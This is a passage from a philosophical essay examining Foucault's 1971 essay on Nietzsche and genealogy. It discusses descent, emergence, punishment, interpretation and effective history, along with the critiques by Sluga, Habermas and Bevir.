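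That is a guess about a period without records, but a historian can study some of the body's past, because many monastic rules, factory timetables and hospital menus survive. In the fifth part of the essay, Foucault says that rhythms of work, rest and holidays break the body in, and that both eating habits and moral laws can poison it. He is drawing on a passage in *The Gay Science* where Nietzsche asks whether anyone has studied the effects of a regular schedule of work and festivals, or the moral effects of different foods. Kelley, in *The Body of Ideas*, argues that such bodily experience is important data for a genealogist, because morality is something people live through as well as a set of beliefs. A historian who reads a treatise on fasting to learn why monks thought hunger was good for them also needs to know how hungry they were.

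Foucault calls the body "the inscribed surface of events". The published translation adds that language traces these events, which suggests that language does the inscribing. In O'Farrell's version, language merely notes events and ideas dissolve them, while the body bears their marks. For example, someone who rejected the doctrine behind a fast long ago may still feel guilty after a large meal.

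Stiegler (2016), in *Le demi-hommage de Michel Foucault à la généalogie nietzschéenne*, objects that Foucault makes the body passive. Nietzsche wanted to start from the body and its physiology, and he took sides in the biological disputes of his day because he thought living things actively reinterpret their own past. Foucault mostly describes what is done to the body. He does say that it produces desires and "constructs resistances", but Stiegler is right that he doesn't explain what in the body would resist.

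### Race and inherited weakness

The Nietzsche passages behind this part of the essay are uglier than Foucault's summary suggests. In a footnote on race, Foucault cites, among others, a section of the *Genealogy* where Nietzsche contrasts a blond conquering race with the dark-haired people it subdued, and wonders whether modern democracy is the conquered race's revenge. He also cites a section of *Beyond Good and Evil* where Nietzsche says that people of mixed ancestry inherit conflicting drives that usually weaken them.

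Foucault keeps the mixture and conflict in Nietzsche's account but drops race as an explanation. He says that descent does not look for the general traits that would let us call a person or an idea "Greek" or "English". He also leaves out Nietzsche's politics. Sluga points out in his essay for Truth and Power that Nietzsche wrote at about the same time of a "master race" that would work on humanity as artists do. Nietzsche also mocks the Germans for their racial pride in *The Gay Science*, so Foucault's use of mixture against purity has some support in Nietzsche, but Foucault doesn't tell his readers how much he has removed.

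Foucault also keeps more from Nietzsche than he should. He writes that if fathers mistake effects for causes or believe in an afterlife, "the bodies of their children will suffer". This is wrong as biology, because children don't biologically inherit their parents' errors of reasoning. It makes better sense as a remark about households. A father who believes that illness is a punishment may not call a doctor, and his children share his meals and routine. These effects would reach a child he adopted at birth but not a biological child brought up elsewhere.

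Foucault knew that ideas of heredity had a history. When he applied to the Collège de France in 1969, he proposed a course on the science of heredity, from animal breeding to genetics. Ryan McDermott's *What Foucault Meant When He Said “Genealogy”*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, traces this research into the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where Foucault describes how the nineteenth-century middle class worried about degeneration and hoped to improve the race by careful breeding. By then he was treating talk of inherited weakness as something to explain, though in 1971 he had still partly used that language himself.

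### Family trees, influences and species

An ordinary family tree is often what the philosopher Raymond Geuss calls a pedigree. *what was nietzsche thinking* (2014) lists the features of a pedigree. It aims to honour something, starts from a single origin that is the real source of that thing's value, and follows an unbroken line in which every step preserves the value. Some churches trace their bishops back to the apostles in this way, and a gap in the line would be a serious problem for them. Descent in Foucault's sense has no single starting point and no value to hand on, so a gap means only that the historian doesn't know what happened there.

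In a 1978 lecture, published in English in *The Politics of Truth* (2007), Foucault contrasted genealogy with any account that traces many effects back to one main cause. He wanted genealogy to find a network of many causes of different kinds. A chart of one person's ancestors is a partial analogy, since it widens with each generation back. But the chart contains only people, and an idea may descend from things as different as a diet, a filing system and a lawsuit.

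McDermott thinks that Foucault nevertheless had in mind a real kind of family history, practised by aristocrats who studied bloodlines to arrange useful marriages. In another lecture of the same year, Foucault said that genealogy reconstructs "a whole network of alliances, communications, and points of support". The comparison with aristocratic family history suits that lecture better than the 1971 essay, in which an idea's ancestors mostly come together by accident.

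A history of influences has a different flaw: it tends to assume that an idea stays the same as it travels, and it usually admits only other thinkers as ancestors. It might say that Schopenhauer's pessimism passed to Wagner and the young Nietzsche, and cite similar sentences as evidence. Foucault says that descent is not a matter of resemblance, and he includes the events "against which" a thing took shape as well as those that helped it. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* he had already complained that "influence" was too magical a notion to explain how anything passes from one person to another. He can accept that Nietzsche read Schopenhauer, but he would ask what Nietzsche did with what he read and what else was acting on him at the time.

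Foucault's reason for rejecting the comparison with evolution is weaker. He associates evolution with a gradual curve and nature with reassuring stability. Stiegler replies that evolutionary biology describes nothing so reassuring, and that Foucault knew it. In 1970 Foucault had reviewed a book by the biologist François Jacob and compared genetic mutations to the blunders of a distracted scribe.

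She also points to the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who argued in 1979 that some features of living things began as by-products. They compared these features to the triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which the builders couldn't avoid leaving and artists later decorated. Such by-products are very close to the accidents that Foucault wanted historians to find. He had a better reason available, which is that practices from different sources merge all the time, as legal argument and monastic learning did in Mabillon's book, while animal species rarely merge again once they have separated.

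### Which ancestors should the historian report?

If every idea has endless sources, a historian can make it look noble or disgraceful by choosing among them. Foucault accepts that the search for sources has no natural end. In the 1978 lecture he says that genealogy has no "principle of closure", because it deals with people whose decisions are never wholly certain and every set of dealings between them belongs to a wider one.

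Foucault partly answers this in the same lecture, where he says that the analysis should make a thing intelligible through whatever makes it singular. Mabillon needed ink to write his rules, but so did anyone writing a letter, so ink doesn't explain what was distinctive about the rules. A historian therefore has to begin with a narrow question, such as why scholars began to test charters by their handwriting and seals when many earlier readers had taken them on trust. A question like this excludes most of the endless sources.

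The historian should then ask how each remaining candidate reached what it is supposed to explain, and whether the result would have been different without it. A likeness between a footnote and a legal citation is only a reason to start looking. A scholar's letter asking a lawyer how courts detect forgeries would be much better evidence that scholars took their methods from the courts. If scholars who had no contact with the courts developed the same tests, that would be evidence against it.

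A genealogist can still be biased towards scandal, as Foucault tends to be. He tells the genealogist to attend to the "petty malice" of beginnings, and someone who follows that advice will report the feud between two scholars and leave out their curiosity. This replaces a single noble source with a single shameful one. One safeguard is to choose which archive to search before knowing what is in it, and to report the respectable ancestors along with the others. Historians with different questions will still find different ancestors. A historian of law may find Mabillon's ancestors in the courtroom and a historian of religion may find them in the monastery library, and both can be right as long as neither claims to have found them all.

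## What does the study of emergence look for?

Even a complete list of a thing's ancestors doesn't explain what brought them together, or why anyone has kept the result. Foucault addresses these questions in the fourth part of his essay, using the German word *Entstehung*, "emergence", for the moment at which something arises. He thinks that things arise, and later change their meaning, through a conflict of forces. What we see today is only the latest in a series of such conflicts, though we tend to mistake it for the conclusion.

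Foucault's examples are the eye and punishment. He writes that the eye first served hunting and war, so it was not always meant for contemplation, and that punishment has had purposes other than setting an example. Nietzsche had gone further in *The Dawn of Day* (an older English title of *The Dawn*). He supposed that even sight was not the eye's first purpose, and that the eye began to see only after "pure hazard" had helped to put the apparatus together. The punishment example comes from the second essay of the *Genealogy*, and much of Foucault's fourth part is hard to follow without it.

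### Punishment and its purposes

In sections 12 and 13 of that essay, Nietzsche turns his objection to Rée's account of deterrence into a general rule for historians. He writes in *On the Genealogy of Morality* that how a thing began and what it is now for are entirely separate questions. Stronger powers keep taking over what already exists and giving it new purposes, obscuring or erasing the old ones.

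He therefore divides punishment into its procedure and its meaning. The procedure is a fairly fixed sequence of acts, which he compares to a drama. The meaning is what people expect the procedure to achieve, and it changes much more easily. He thinks the procedure is older than its use as punishment. The *Second Essay*, in the Standard Ebooks translation, traces the procedures back to war. In its account, early communities treated a lawbreaker like a conquered enemy, without rights or mercy.

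Nietzsche then lists eleven purposes people have found for punishment. It can stop an offender from doing more harm, pay a debt to the victim, keep a disturbance from spreading, or make people afraid of those in charge. A society can send a criminal to the mines to work off the advantages he used to enjoy. Victors have made punishment a festival for mocking a beaten enemy. Punishment can also help the offender or the spectators remember a rule, or serve as a fee the offender pays to whoever protects him from the victim's revenge. Nietzsche leaves out remorse because he thinks prison mostly makes people harder and colder.

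A judge who sends a burglar to prison today may have several of these purposes in mind and be unable to say which was decisive. Nietzsche concludes that nobody can define punishment, since "only something which has no history can be defined". This is too strong, because we could define punishment as harm that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule, and most of his cases would fit. But his point was about what the harm is for, which this definition leaves out.

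Nietzsche admits that he compiled his list from limited and random material, and he gives no dates. The history of English prisons provides some of the missing evidence. In the Assize of Clarendon of 1166, Henry II ordered gaols for counties that had none, so that sheriffs could hold suspects until the king's judges arrived. For centuries afterwards, gaols mainly held debtors and people awaiting trial. Imprisonment became the usual punishment for serious crime only in the nineteenth century, when some reformers also hoped that solitude would make prisoners repent. Someone who studied a modern prison would learn a good deal about deterrence and reform, but would probably not guess that the county gaols were first meant for holding suspects before trial.

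Present use can explain why people keep a thing. It explains why they first made it only if they had that use in mind, and a historian needs records to find out whether they did. Biologists face the same problem. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. The black heron now also uses its wings to shade the water so that it can see fish. Tahar (2022), in *Biological constraints as norms in evolution*, reports that Stephen Jay Gould quoted Nietzsche's section 12 with approval. *Adaptation and Exaptation* cites Gould's view that hardly any principle of historical reasoning is more important than separating present use from origin. It adds that nobody could discover who won the Battle of Britain by inspecting a microwave oven, although the oven came out of wartime radar.

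Nietzsche's principle is that how a thing began and what it is for are separate questions. He goes beyond this principle when he assumes, by analogy, that the procedure existed before it was used as punishment. The two questions sometimes have the same answer, because some procedures were created to punish. French officials adopted the guillotine in 1792 to execute people quickly and in the same way whatever their rank, and France still used it for executions in 1977.

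### A conflict without an author

Foucault uses "conflict" broadly. Following Nietzsche, he describes a group that becomes tough and uniform under constant threat. Once the group has overcome the threat, its members compete with one another and individual differences appear. An institution can also be in conflict with itself. Foucault says the Reformation began where the Church was least corrupt, because German Catholicism was still strong enough to turn against its own body and history.

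Foucault's main example is the concept of goodness, which he places in the gap between Nietzsche's nobles and the people beneath them. He calls this gap a "non-place", meaning that the two sides share no common ground. Since "bad" and "evil" belonged to different scales, the two sides were answering different questions, and neither designed the morality that came out of their struggle. He concludes that "no one is responsible for an emergence" and that no one can take pride in it.

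Foucault is right that conflicts often have results that nobody wanted. Two bakers on the same street may each cut the price of bread to ruin the other, until both sell at a price neither would have chosen. But each baker is responsible for his own price cuts, and if one goes bankrupt, his family may reasonably blame the other. Foucault's argument supports the claim that an emergence has no author, but it doesn't show that the people involved are not responsible for what they did. The bakers also share a street and customers, so his "non-place" describes some conflicts much better than others.

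### Taking over the rules

According to Foucault, a group that wins a conflict fixes its domination in rituals, rights, obligations and debts. He argues that rules satisfy violence instead of tempering it. Humanity, in his view, installs each new form of violence in a system of rules, and so "proceeds from domination to domination" without ever reaching a final peace under law. He rejects the traditional story in which people grow tired of war and agree to live under laws. Nietzsche had likewise called it a fantasy that the state began with a contract.

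The losers have a chance, however, because "rules are empty in themselves" and people can bend them to any purpose. Foucault says that success in history goes to those who seize the rules, invert their meaning and turn them against whoever first imposed them.

The English jury is a good example. The same assize of 1166 that ordered new gaols required juries of sworn men from each neighbourhood to tell the king's officials whom they suspected of murder or robbery. Later, royal courts also used sworn neighbours to decide whether the accused was guilty. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, who were tried after Penn preached in the street. The court locked the jurors up without food and fined them for their verdict. One of them, Edward Bushel, refused to pay and went to prison. Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him, ruling that judges could not punish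 jurors for a verdict. Jurors could now protect people from the king's judges, using an institution that had served the king.

Foucault calls this kind of takeover "interpretation". He thinks that to interpret is to take over a system of rules, by force or by stealth, and make it serve a new will. If interpreting meant slowly uncovering a meaning hidden in an origin, he says, only metaphysics could interpret human history. On his account, the history of morals is a series of these takeovers, and the genealogist should record each one as an event.

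Vaughan's reasoning suggests that the rules were not empty, though. He argued that jurors came from the neighbourhood and might know things about a case that the judge didn't, so the judge could not be sure that they had gone against the evidence. He used the jury's old purpose to defend its new independence. Because the argument relied on jurors' local knowledge, he could not have made it for a panel of royal clerks.

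Gould made a similar reservation when he quoted Nietzsche. Tahar reports that Gould thought the original reason for a feature still limits and directs its later uses. A bird's feathers can help it fly, but natural selection had to work with a structure that had evolved for something else. *Nietzsche's Pragmatic Genealogy of Justice* (Queloz, 2017) argues that new interpretations of a concept often only obscure its earlier functions, so the concept we inherit is a mixture of many of them. Nietzsche also thought that a new purpose could obliterate an old one, but his account of punishment as a mixture of meanings supports Queloz. A historian should therefore ask which earlier purposes a rule still carries, as well as who has seized it.

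### Sluga on interpretation

Hans Sluga, in his essay for Truth and Power, objects that Foucault gives only one short paragraph to interpretation, which is central for Nietzsche. Nietzsche wrote that there are no moral phenomena, only a moral interpretation of phenomena. On Sluga's reading, people have already interpreted the phenomena in other ways before they interpret them morally, so there is no layer of bare facts underneath. A genealogist has to separate these layers of interpretation. This explains why Nietzsche's history of morality begins with human beings, whereas Rée's would have to go back to the social instincts of animals.

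Sluga takes an example from *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche says that the founder of a religion picks out an existing way of life and interprets it in a way that makes it seem supremely valuable. Jesus, or more likely Paul, found the life of humble people in the Roman provinces and read the highest meaning into it, which gave them the courage to despise other ways of living.

Foucault's paragraph on interpretation is short, but it contains his conclusion about the whole of human history, so he clearly considered interpretation important. Sluga calls the paragraph a plausible summary of Nietzsche and attributes its brevity to a distrust of interpretation that Foucault had already shown in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. More seriously, Foucault describes interpretation only as a seizure of rules. Nietzsche's Paul offered the provincials a reason to value what they were already doing, without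 having to take any rules away from them, and they accepted it because it made sense of their lives. Nietzsche would still call this will to power, but a historian who looked only for a seizure would miss why Paul's interpretation succeeded.

Nietzsche described people as putting new interpretations on older ones. Sluga thinks this idea returned in a different form in the late 1970s, when Foucault described political power as power that acts on other relations of power, such as those between parents and children or teachers and pupils.

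### Does every change come from domination?

Foucault writes that a single drama, domination, is "endlessly repeated" wherever things emerge. Nietzsche's own account of justice as an exchange, in *Human, All Too Human*, is a counterexample. According to Queloz, this exchange would arise when two parties want things that they can't both have and are so evenly matched that a fight would badly hurt them both. If they also want to survive and can reason about the consequences, they will negotiate. The Athenians, by contrast, were much stronger than the Melians, so they refused even to discuss justice with them.

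Queloz reads this as a simplified model of how justice could have arisen, so it isn't evidence of how justice did arise. But it shows that Nietzsche didn't trace every value to domination. In 1887, the *Second Essay* still describes the earliest justice as the willingness of people of about equal power to come to terms, though it adds that they forced weaker people to settle too. Foucault, by contrast, denies that a calculation of usefulness gave rise to law. A defender could save Foucault's claim about conflict by pointing out that two evenly matched enemies are still in a conflict of forces, but would have to give up his claim about domination, because neither enemy dominates the other.

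Foucault also leaves out what Nietzsche says about mercy. In the same essay, Nietzsche argues that strong powers establish laws to end the fury of revenge, partly by protecting offenders from their victims. As a community grows more powerful, it takes offences less seriously and its penal law becomes milder. Nietzsche even imagines a society so sure of its strength that it lets wrongdoers go unpunished. Foucault could still describe this history as a series of dominations, since every stage involves a stronger party, but that description would hide the difference between an outlaw whom anyone may kill and a thief who pays a fine.

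Discoveries are even harder to fit into this account. In the early nineteenth century people inhaled ether at parties. In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, used it to keep a patient still during an operation, and by December surgeons in London were using it too. Ether had acquired a new purpose, just as Nietzsche says things do, and the speed on which surgeons had prided themselves now mattered less. There was a bitter quarrel over who deserved the credit, but surgeons adopted ether because it worked, not because of the quarrel.

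Calling this the domination of surgeons over pain, or of the new method over the old, would make the word too broad to distinguish anything. Sluga makes this criticism of the slogan "everything is political" in Truth and Power, and notes that Foucault was careful not to endorse it. By the early 1970s Foucault was also telling Gilles Deleuze that the concept of domination was too fluid and needed analysis. His experience with prisons from 1971 onwards persuaded him that power produces things as well as forbidding them. He seems to have recognised that the vocabulary of the 1971 essay was too crude.

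Historical Materialism's *On Jan Rehmann’s Deconstructing Postmodern Nietzscheanism* discusses a further objection, this one political. Rehmann charges that Foucault and Deleuze screen out Nietzsche's central ideas as a philosopher of domination and hierarchy. The charge needs adjusting for Foucault's essay, which talks about domination constantly but omits Nietzsche's approval of it, as it does when treating descent. In the section on punishment that Foucault relies on, Nietzsche says that sacrificing humanity as a whole to one stronger species of man would be progress, and he complains about the democratic dislike of everything that rules.

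### Plato at Syracuse

Foucault's demand that genealogists also record what failed to happen rests on a section of *The Dawn*. Nietzsche observes that Plato went to Sicily three times, when a united Greek state seemed to be forming in the Mediterranean. Plato hoped to lay down customs and regulate everyone's daily life, as Mohammed later did for the Arabs. Nietzsche thinks the plan could have worked, since Christianity's far less credible ideas did. With "a few hazards less and a few hazards more", southern Europe would have become Platonic, and we might now worship Plato as the "good principle" instead of remembering him as a dreamer.

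Near misses like this one can be evidence of contingency, since they suggest that small changes along the way would have altered the outcome. Historians can easily overlook them because the losing side often leaves no heirs to look after its papers. The surviving records then make the winner's success look more inevitable than it was.

Most failed plans were never close to succeeding, so a historian has to show both that a given plan had a real chance and that it failed because of something that could easily have gone differently. Nietzsche argues for the first by comparing Plato with Mohammed and the early Christians, but he doesn't say what went wrong in Syracuse. Within months of Plato's second visit, the young tyrant Dionysius II banished Dion, Plato's main ally at court. Plato was unlucky if Dion's enemies simply got to Dionysius first, but he probably never had much of a chance if any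 tyrant would have turned against advisers who wanted to limit his power.

Even when an event really did almost go the other way, the long-run result might have been the same. If Edward Bushel had paid his fine, Vaughan would not have ruled on his case. But the House of Commons had already declared in 1667 that fining jurors for their verdicts was illegal, so another juror would probably have won a similar case before long. The ruling's date, 1670, and Bushel's part in it were largely matters of luck, but the rule itself depended much less on luck.

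### Chance and the will to power

In the fifth part of the essay, Foucault describes a world without providence or final causes, and quotes Nietzsche's line from *The Dawn* about "the iron hand of necessity shaking the dice-box of chance". Nietzsche suggests there that there may be no will or purpose, and that our intentions may only be throws of the dice that happen to look sensible. Six years later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he seems to take the opposite view, complaining that his contemporaries would rather accept "absolute randomness" than the theory that a will to power is at work in everything that happens. Foucault cites both passages and connects them by saying that every attempt to master chance through the will to power raises the stakes and creates the risk of an even greater chance.

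The two ideas can be reconciled, because each takeover can be deliberate without anyone having intended the whole series. Suppose a farm changes hands three times. The first buyer wants to raise sheep, the next to grow timber and the last to build a golf course. Each imposes his purpose on the land, but they come in that order because of a death, a debt and a divorce. Nietzsche says much the same in section 12, where he writes that the causes of successive interpretations need not be connected and may replace one another at random.

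This doesn't show that a will to power is at work in all events, and a genealogist doesn't need to assume that it is. Gould accepted that a thing's purpose is separate from its beginning without accepting the rest of Nietzsche's theory, since natural selection can turn a warm covering into a wing without any will. The surgeons who took up ether did have a purpose, but it was to operate without causing pain.

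Salanskis's doubt about whether Nietzsche's accidents could have turned out otherwise applies here too, because in the image of the dice-box, necessity shakes the dice. A historian doesn't have to settle that question. Even if every event has causes that made it unavoidable, she can still ask how much would have changed if one small thing, such as a tyrant's mood or a juror's patience, had been different.

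## What kind of history is this, and can it claim to be true?

In the fifth part of his essay, Foucault compares the study of descent and emergence with the history that historians usually write. He thinks that most historians look at the past from outside time, as if it were already complete. They can do this, he says, only because they believe in eternal truth, an immortal soul and a consciousness that always stays the same. His alternative, "effective history", does without these beliefs. By the end of the essay, it leads him to claim that all knowledge rests on injustice, which may make readers wonder why they should believe his own account.

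### History without constants

Foucault has already told genealogists to look for a history in feelings, instincts and the body. He concludes that nothing in human beings is stable enough for us to recognise ourselves in other people, or to understand them on that basis.

Suppose a woman finds a letter from 1740 in which her ancestor, a tenant farmer, calls a landowner his friend and asks him to find a post for his son. She is touched that the two men were so fond of each other, but she has misread the letter because she thought she recognised a feeling. In eighteenth-century England, people also used "friend" for relatives, patrons and others who could help them, and the farmer may have disliked the landowner.

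Foucault's conclusion is still too strong. The woman can make sense of the letter only because she knows what it is to want something for a child. Foucault also assumes a constant, since he thinks people have repeated the same drama of domination in every period. He would have done better to say that historians should check anything they take to be constant.

Foucault also changes what counts as an event. He means "the reversal of a relationship of forces" rather than a treaty, a reign or a battle. One example is when people take over a vocabulary and turn it against those who once used it. In 1906 a *Daily Mail* journalist coined "suffragette" to mock militant campaigners for women's votes. The campaigners adopted the word and made it the title of their newspaper in 1912. A textbook might give only the date of the 1918 Act that let some British women vote in parliamentary elections. But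 the Act also reversed a relationship of forces, because politicians now needed women's votes, so Foucault draws too sharp a contrast between such reversals and the events in conventional histories.

Effective history also studies what is close at hand, such as diet, digestion and the nerves. Foucault says that traditional historians gaze up at noble periods and lofty ideas like frogs at the foot of a mountain. He prefers the approach of a doctor, who looks closely at a patient and then steps back to say what is distinctive about the case.

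Finally, Foucault wants historians to be open about their standpoint. He says they usually take great pains to hide when and where they are writing and which side they prefer. If the historian of a miners' strike is a mine owner's grandson, readers would probably want to know, so that they could check more carefully whether he is fair to the miners. They would need to check even if he disclosed this, because he could still get facts such as the miners' wages wrong.

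### "Made for cutting"

The best-known sentence in this part of the essay is "knowledge is not made for understanding; it is made for cutting." The French verb, *trancher*, can mean to slice or to settle a question. Foucault seems mainly to mean slicing, because he has just said that history should disrupt the continuity we imagine between the past and ourselves. By "understanding" he means the comfort of finding ourselves in the past, which the woman with the letter had until she learned what "friend" could mean.

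In his essay for Truth and Power, Hans Sluga takes the sentence to mean that genealogy is a practical tool and cannot claim a detached, timeless truth. But knowledge made for cutting still has to be accurate, because a surgeon who is wrong about where an artery runs may kill the patient. Such knowledge can also improve our understanding, as it did with the letter.

### Where historians come from

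In the sixth part Foucault applies genealogy to historians. He says their descent is humble, because history comes from the common people and speaks to them. The historian wants to know everything and refuses to rank anything, which Foucault, following Nietzsche, calls a lack of taste and "base curiosity". Foucault compares him to a demagogue, because he tells his readers that no past is greater than their present, much as a demagogue tells the crowd that nobody is greater than they are. Both hide their spite, the demagogue behind talk of truth and the historian behind talk of objectivity. The historian also suppresses his own preferences so thoroughly that Foucault places him among the ascetics, and he then finds an eternal will at work in the past.

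Foucault places the emergence of history in nineteenth-century Europe. He describes Europeans of that time as too mixed in ancestry to know who they were and too weak to create works of their own, so they lived among other people's monuments. He says that great periods, by contrast, had no curiosity about their predecessors.

He names no historian, but some of this fits Leopold von Ranke, the most famous German historian of the century. Ranke wrote that he wished he could extinguish his own self and let only the things speak, and he believed that God's hand was visible in history. The portrait also ties the historian to the common people, which fits Ranke badly, since in 1854 he gave a private course of lectures to the King of Bavaria.

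Foucault's use of Nietzsche is also doubtful here. Foucault says the historian's objectivity requires a belief in final causes, and quotes section 26 of the third essay of the *Genealogy*. Nietzsche does call modern historians ascetic in that section, but he also says they reject all teleology and want only to hold up a mirror.

Foucault thinks that history, despite its bad pedigree, can become genealogy if someone seizes it and turns it against its own beginnings. He thinks Plato could have done this with the philosophy of Socrates but endorsed it instead, and that the genealogist should not make the same mistake with history. In the first part of the essay Foucault demands "relentless erudition" from the genealogist, and in the sixth he says that historians use meticulous erudition to belittle the past. He wants to keep this erudition but put it to a different use. So he can't believe that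 a base origin is enough to discredit a way of knowing, because that would discredit genealogy too.

### Parody, dissociation and sacrifice

In the last part, Foucault returns to the monumental, antiquarian and critical history that Nietzsche described in 1874, and gives each a new use.

In genealogy, monumental history becomes parody. Foucault says historians have offered confused modern Europeans one costume after another: Roman models for the French Revolution, knight's armour for the Romantics, a German hero's sword for Wagner's admirers. A genealogist puts on so many of these costumes that nobody can take any of them for his real identity. Foucault calls the result a "concerted carnival".

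Antiquarian history becomes dissociation, or the breaking up of identity. Antiquarians look for the roots of the present in soil, language and city, while Foucault wants to show how many unrelated things went into the present. A man might wear his clan's tartan to a wedding and feel that he is dressed as his ancestors were at Culloden in 1746. He then learns that, although he does have Highland ancestors, they probably didn't wear that tartan. Most clan tartans date from the nineteenth century, and a weaving firm at Bannockburn sold some of the patterns under numbers before anyone attached them to a clan.

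For Foucault, critical history becomes the sacrifice of the subject of knowledge, that is, of the person who knows. In Nietzsche's 1874 account, the critic judged the past in the name of a truth he possessed. Foucault judges the critic too. He says that historians who examine their own desire to know find instinct, passion, cruelty and malice behind their apparent neutrality and devotion to truth. He concludes that "all knowledge rests upon injustice" and that nobody has a right to truth, "not even in the act of knowing". He takes from Nietzsche's *The Dawn* the idea that humanity might even perish from its passion for knowledge.

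Foucault is right that knowledge can hurt the person who seeks it. A man who researches his family's fortune may find that it came from the slave trade and no longer be able to think of himself as he did. But this discovery hurts because it is true. If he had no good reason to believe it, he could dismiss it.

### Did Nietzsche mean this by "real history"?

Sluga finds this half of the essay less convincing and its style exaggerated. He objects to "effective" as a translation of *wirklich*, the ordinary German word for "real" or "actual". Foucault's French word, *effectif*, can also mean "actual", so his choice is easier to defend than it looks in English, where "effective history" sounds like history that gets results. Even so, Nietzsche was asking for a history of what had really happened and didn't need a special term for that.

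Sluga also argues that Foucault mistook Nietzsche's opponent. He is clearly right about the preface to the *Genealogy*, where Nietzsche contrasts real history with the guesswork of Paul Rée and the "English" moralists, not with the work of ordinary historians. According to Sluga, the late Nietzsche said little about that work. Section 26 is an exception, but there Nietzsche discusses historians' attitude to life and ideals and doesn't offer genealogy as a rival discipline. Sluga also says that the isolated events Foucault emphasizes play no role in Nietzsche's thought and come from Foucault's own *The Archaeology of Knowledge*.

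The case for parody also relies on a doubtful quotation. In the English version of the essay, Nietzsche hopes that we "can discover" a realm where we may still be original, as parodists of history and buffoons of God. Sluga points out that the German reads only "perhaps we discover", and that Nietzsche is speaking for the mixed modern European, a rather ugly figure who needs a costume. Parody then disappears from Foucault's method, and he presents the prison timetables in *Discipline and Punish* seriously.

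Sluga suggests that Foucault wrote these pages as self-criticism. In *The Order of Things* (1966), he had surveyed the systems of thought of several periods without explaining his own position in history, or how he could understand other periods if his own limited what he could know. Sluga thinks reading Nietzsche made him notice this omission. In 1971 Foucault took the historian's position into account, but he went so far that he raised a new problem.

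### The self-refutation problem

Critics often object that Foucault's claim about knowledge refutes itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. All knowledge rests on injustice and serves a malicious will to know, so nobody has a right to truth.
2. Foucault's history of knowledge is itself a piece of knowledge.
3. His history therefore rests on injustice too, and he has no right to call it true.
4. His readers then have no reason to believe it, and that includes the claim in step 1.

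Foucault could exempt his own history, but step 1 is about all knowledge, so it would then be false. He could also accept step 3, and the last pages of the essay suggest that he does, when he says that the will to truth loses "all claim to truth". But then historians could ignore his criticism of them.

Step 1 combines a claim about motives, that people pursue knowledge out of rivalry, spite or a wish to dominate, with a claim about justification, that they are not entitled to call anything true. Only the second claim produces the contradiction, but the little evidence Foucault offers is about the first. Lorenzo Valla had partisan reasons for attacking the Donation of Constantine, because the king who employed him was quarrelling with the pope. But he also noticed that the document, supposedly from the fourth century, mentioned "satraps" among the officials of Rome, which had none. Around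 1450 Reginald Pecock, an English bishop with no part in the king's quarrel, also argued that the Donation was false. Valla's motives are a good reason to check his work, but they don't make the document genuine.

### Habermas's version

In *The Genealogical Writing of History* (1986), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also applied the objection to Foucault's later work, as he had in his book *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He says that Foucault reduces truth claims to effects of power. One of his examples comes from Paul Veyne, a historian and friend of Foucault's, who wrote about the end of gladiator fights in Rome. A traditional historian might say that Christianity had made the Romans more humane. On Veyne's account, the emperors had stopped treating the people as a flock to guard and begun to treat them as children to educate, who shouldn't watch men kill each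 other. People's arguments against the fights then count only as expressions of a new form of rule.

Habermas replies that such a theory also applies to itself. If claims to truth are only effects of power, then so is Foucault's claim to have exposed the human sciences, such as psychiatry and criminology. Foucault wanted his theory to be better than these sciences. But if "better" means only that it replaces them, he can't give a psychiatrist any reason to change her mind.

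Habermas considers a possible defence of genealogy, based on Foucault's claim in the 1970s that it draws on the knowledge of psychiatric patients, prisoners, nurses and others whom experts had dismissed. Habermas compares this with the view of the young Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist who thought that workers could understand society better because of their place in it. Lukács could say so because he believed that the workers' interest was really everyone's. Foucault had no such theory of history, so on his own account the patients' knowledge would become one more form of power as soon as it prevailed.

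Habermas is right that people who suffer under an institution are sometimes wrong about it. But a simpler reason to listen to patients is that they were on the ward at night, when the doctors had gone home. A historian can treat them as witnesses and compare their reports with the ward records.

In the book, Habermas adds that Foucault reverses the relation between power and truth, because people can act successfully only if the beliefs behind their plans are true. A general who wrongly believes that a river is shallow will lose men crossing it, however large his army. This seems correct, but Foucault can still study how powerful people decide which questions experts investigate.

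Habermas also accuses Foucault of presentism, of claiming to describe the past from outside while dividing it into periods according to what interests him today. Rasiński (2015), in *Genealogia jako krytyka*, thinks the charge is completely mistaken because Foucault never claimed to have left the present behind. Foucault came from a French tradition in the history of science led by Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem. Bachelard held that historians of science have to judge past theories by what scientists now accept, and rewrite their histories when the science changes.

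This is a good answer to the charge of presentism. Rasiński uses the same tradition to answer the charge of relativism, but less successfully. Bachelard could write a history of errors because he thought modern chemists know more than the alchemists did. Foucault can borrow the idea only if he also accepts that some claims are better supported than others, which means giving up the claim that nobody has a right to truth.

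### What a genealogist can claim

Biebricher (2005), in *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche*, argues that Habermas misread Foucault's genealogy as an attempt at a super-science, more objective than the sciences it criticised. Biebricher thinks this was closer to the aim of Foucault's earlier archaeology. As a genealogist, Foucault mixed documents with exaggeration and suggestive analogies, and made only modest claims to truth. He once said he had never written "anything but fictions", though he added that truth was not absent from them.

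If Foucault never claimed to be neutral, Habermas can't discredit him by showing that he wasn't. But this defence has a weakness, because Foucault's rhetoric is, in Biebricher's own terms, meant to persuade readers rather than convince them, and a writer could use the same rhetoric for a false history. A genealogy deserves belief only where readers can check it against the sources.

Mark Bevir gives a better answer in *What Is Genealogy?* (2008). He says that genealogists are committed to the truth of a general view of history, which rejects timeless truths and guaranteed progress, and, more provisionally, of the facts they report. They can therefore claim, like other historians, that their account is the best so far and that new evidence could change it. The general view doesn't refute itself either, because the belief that every belief has a history can have a history too and still be true.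 Foucault contradicts himself only when he adds that no belief has a right to truth.

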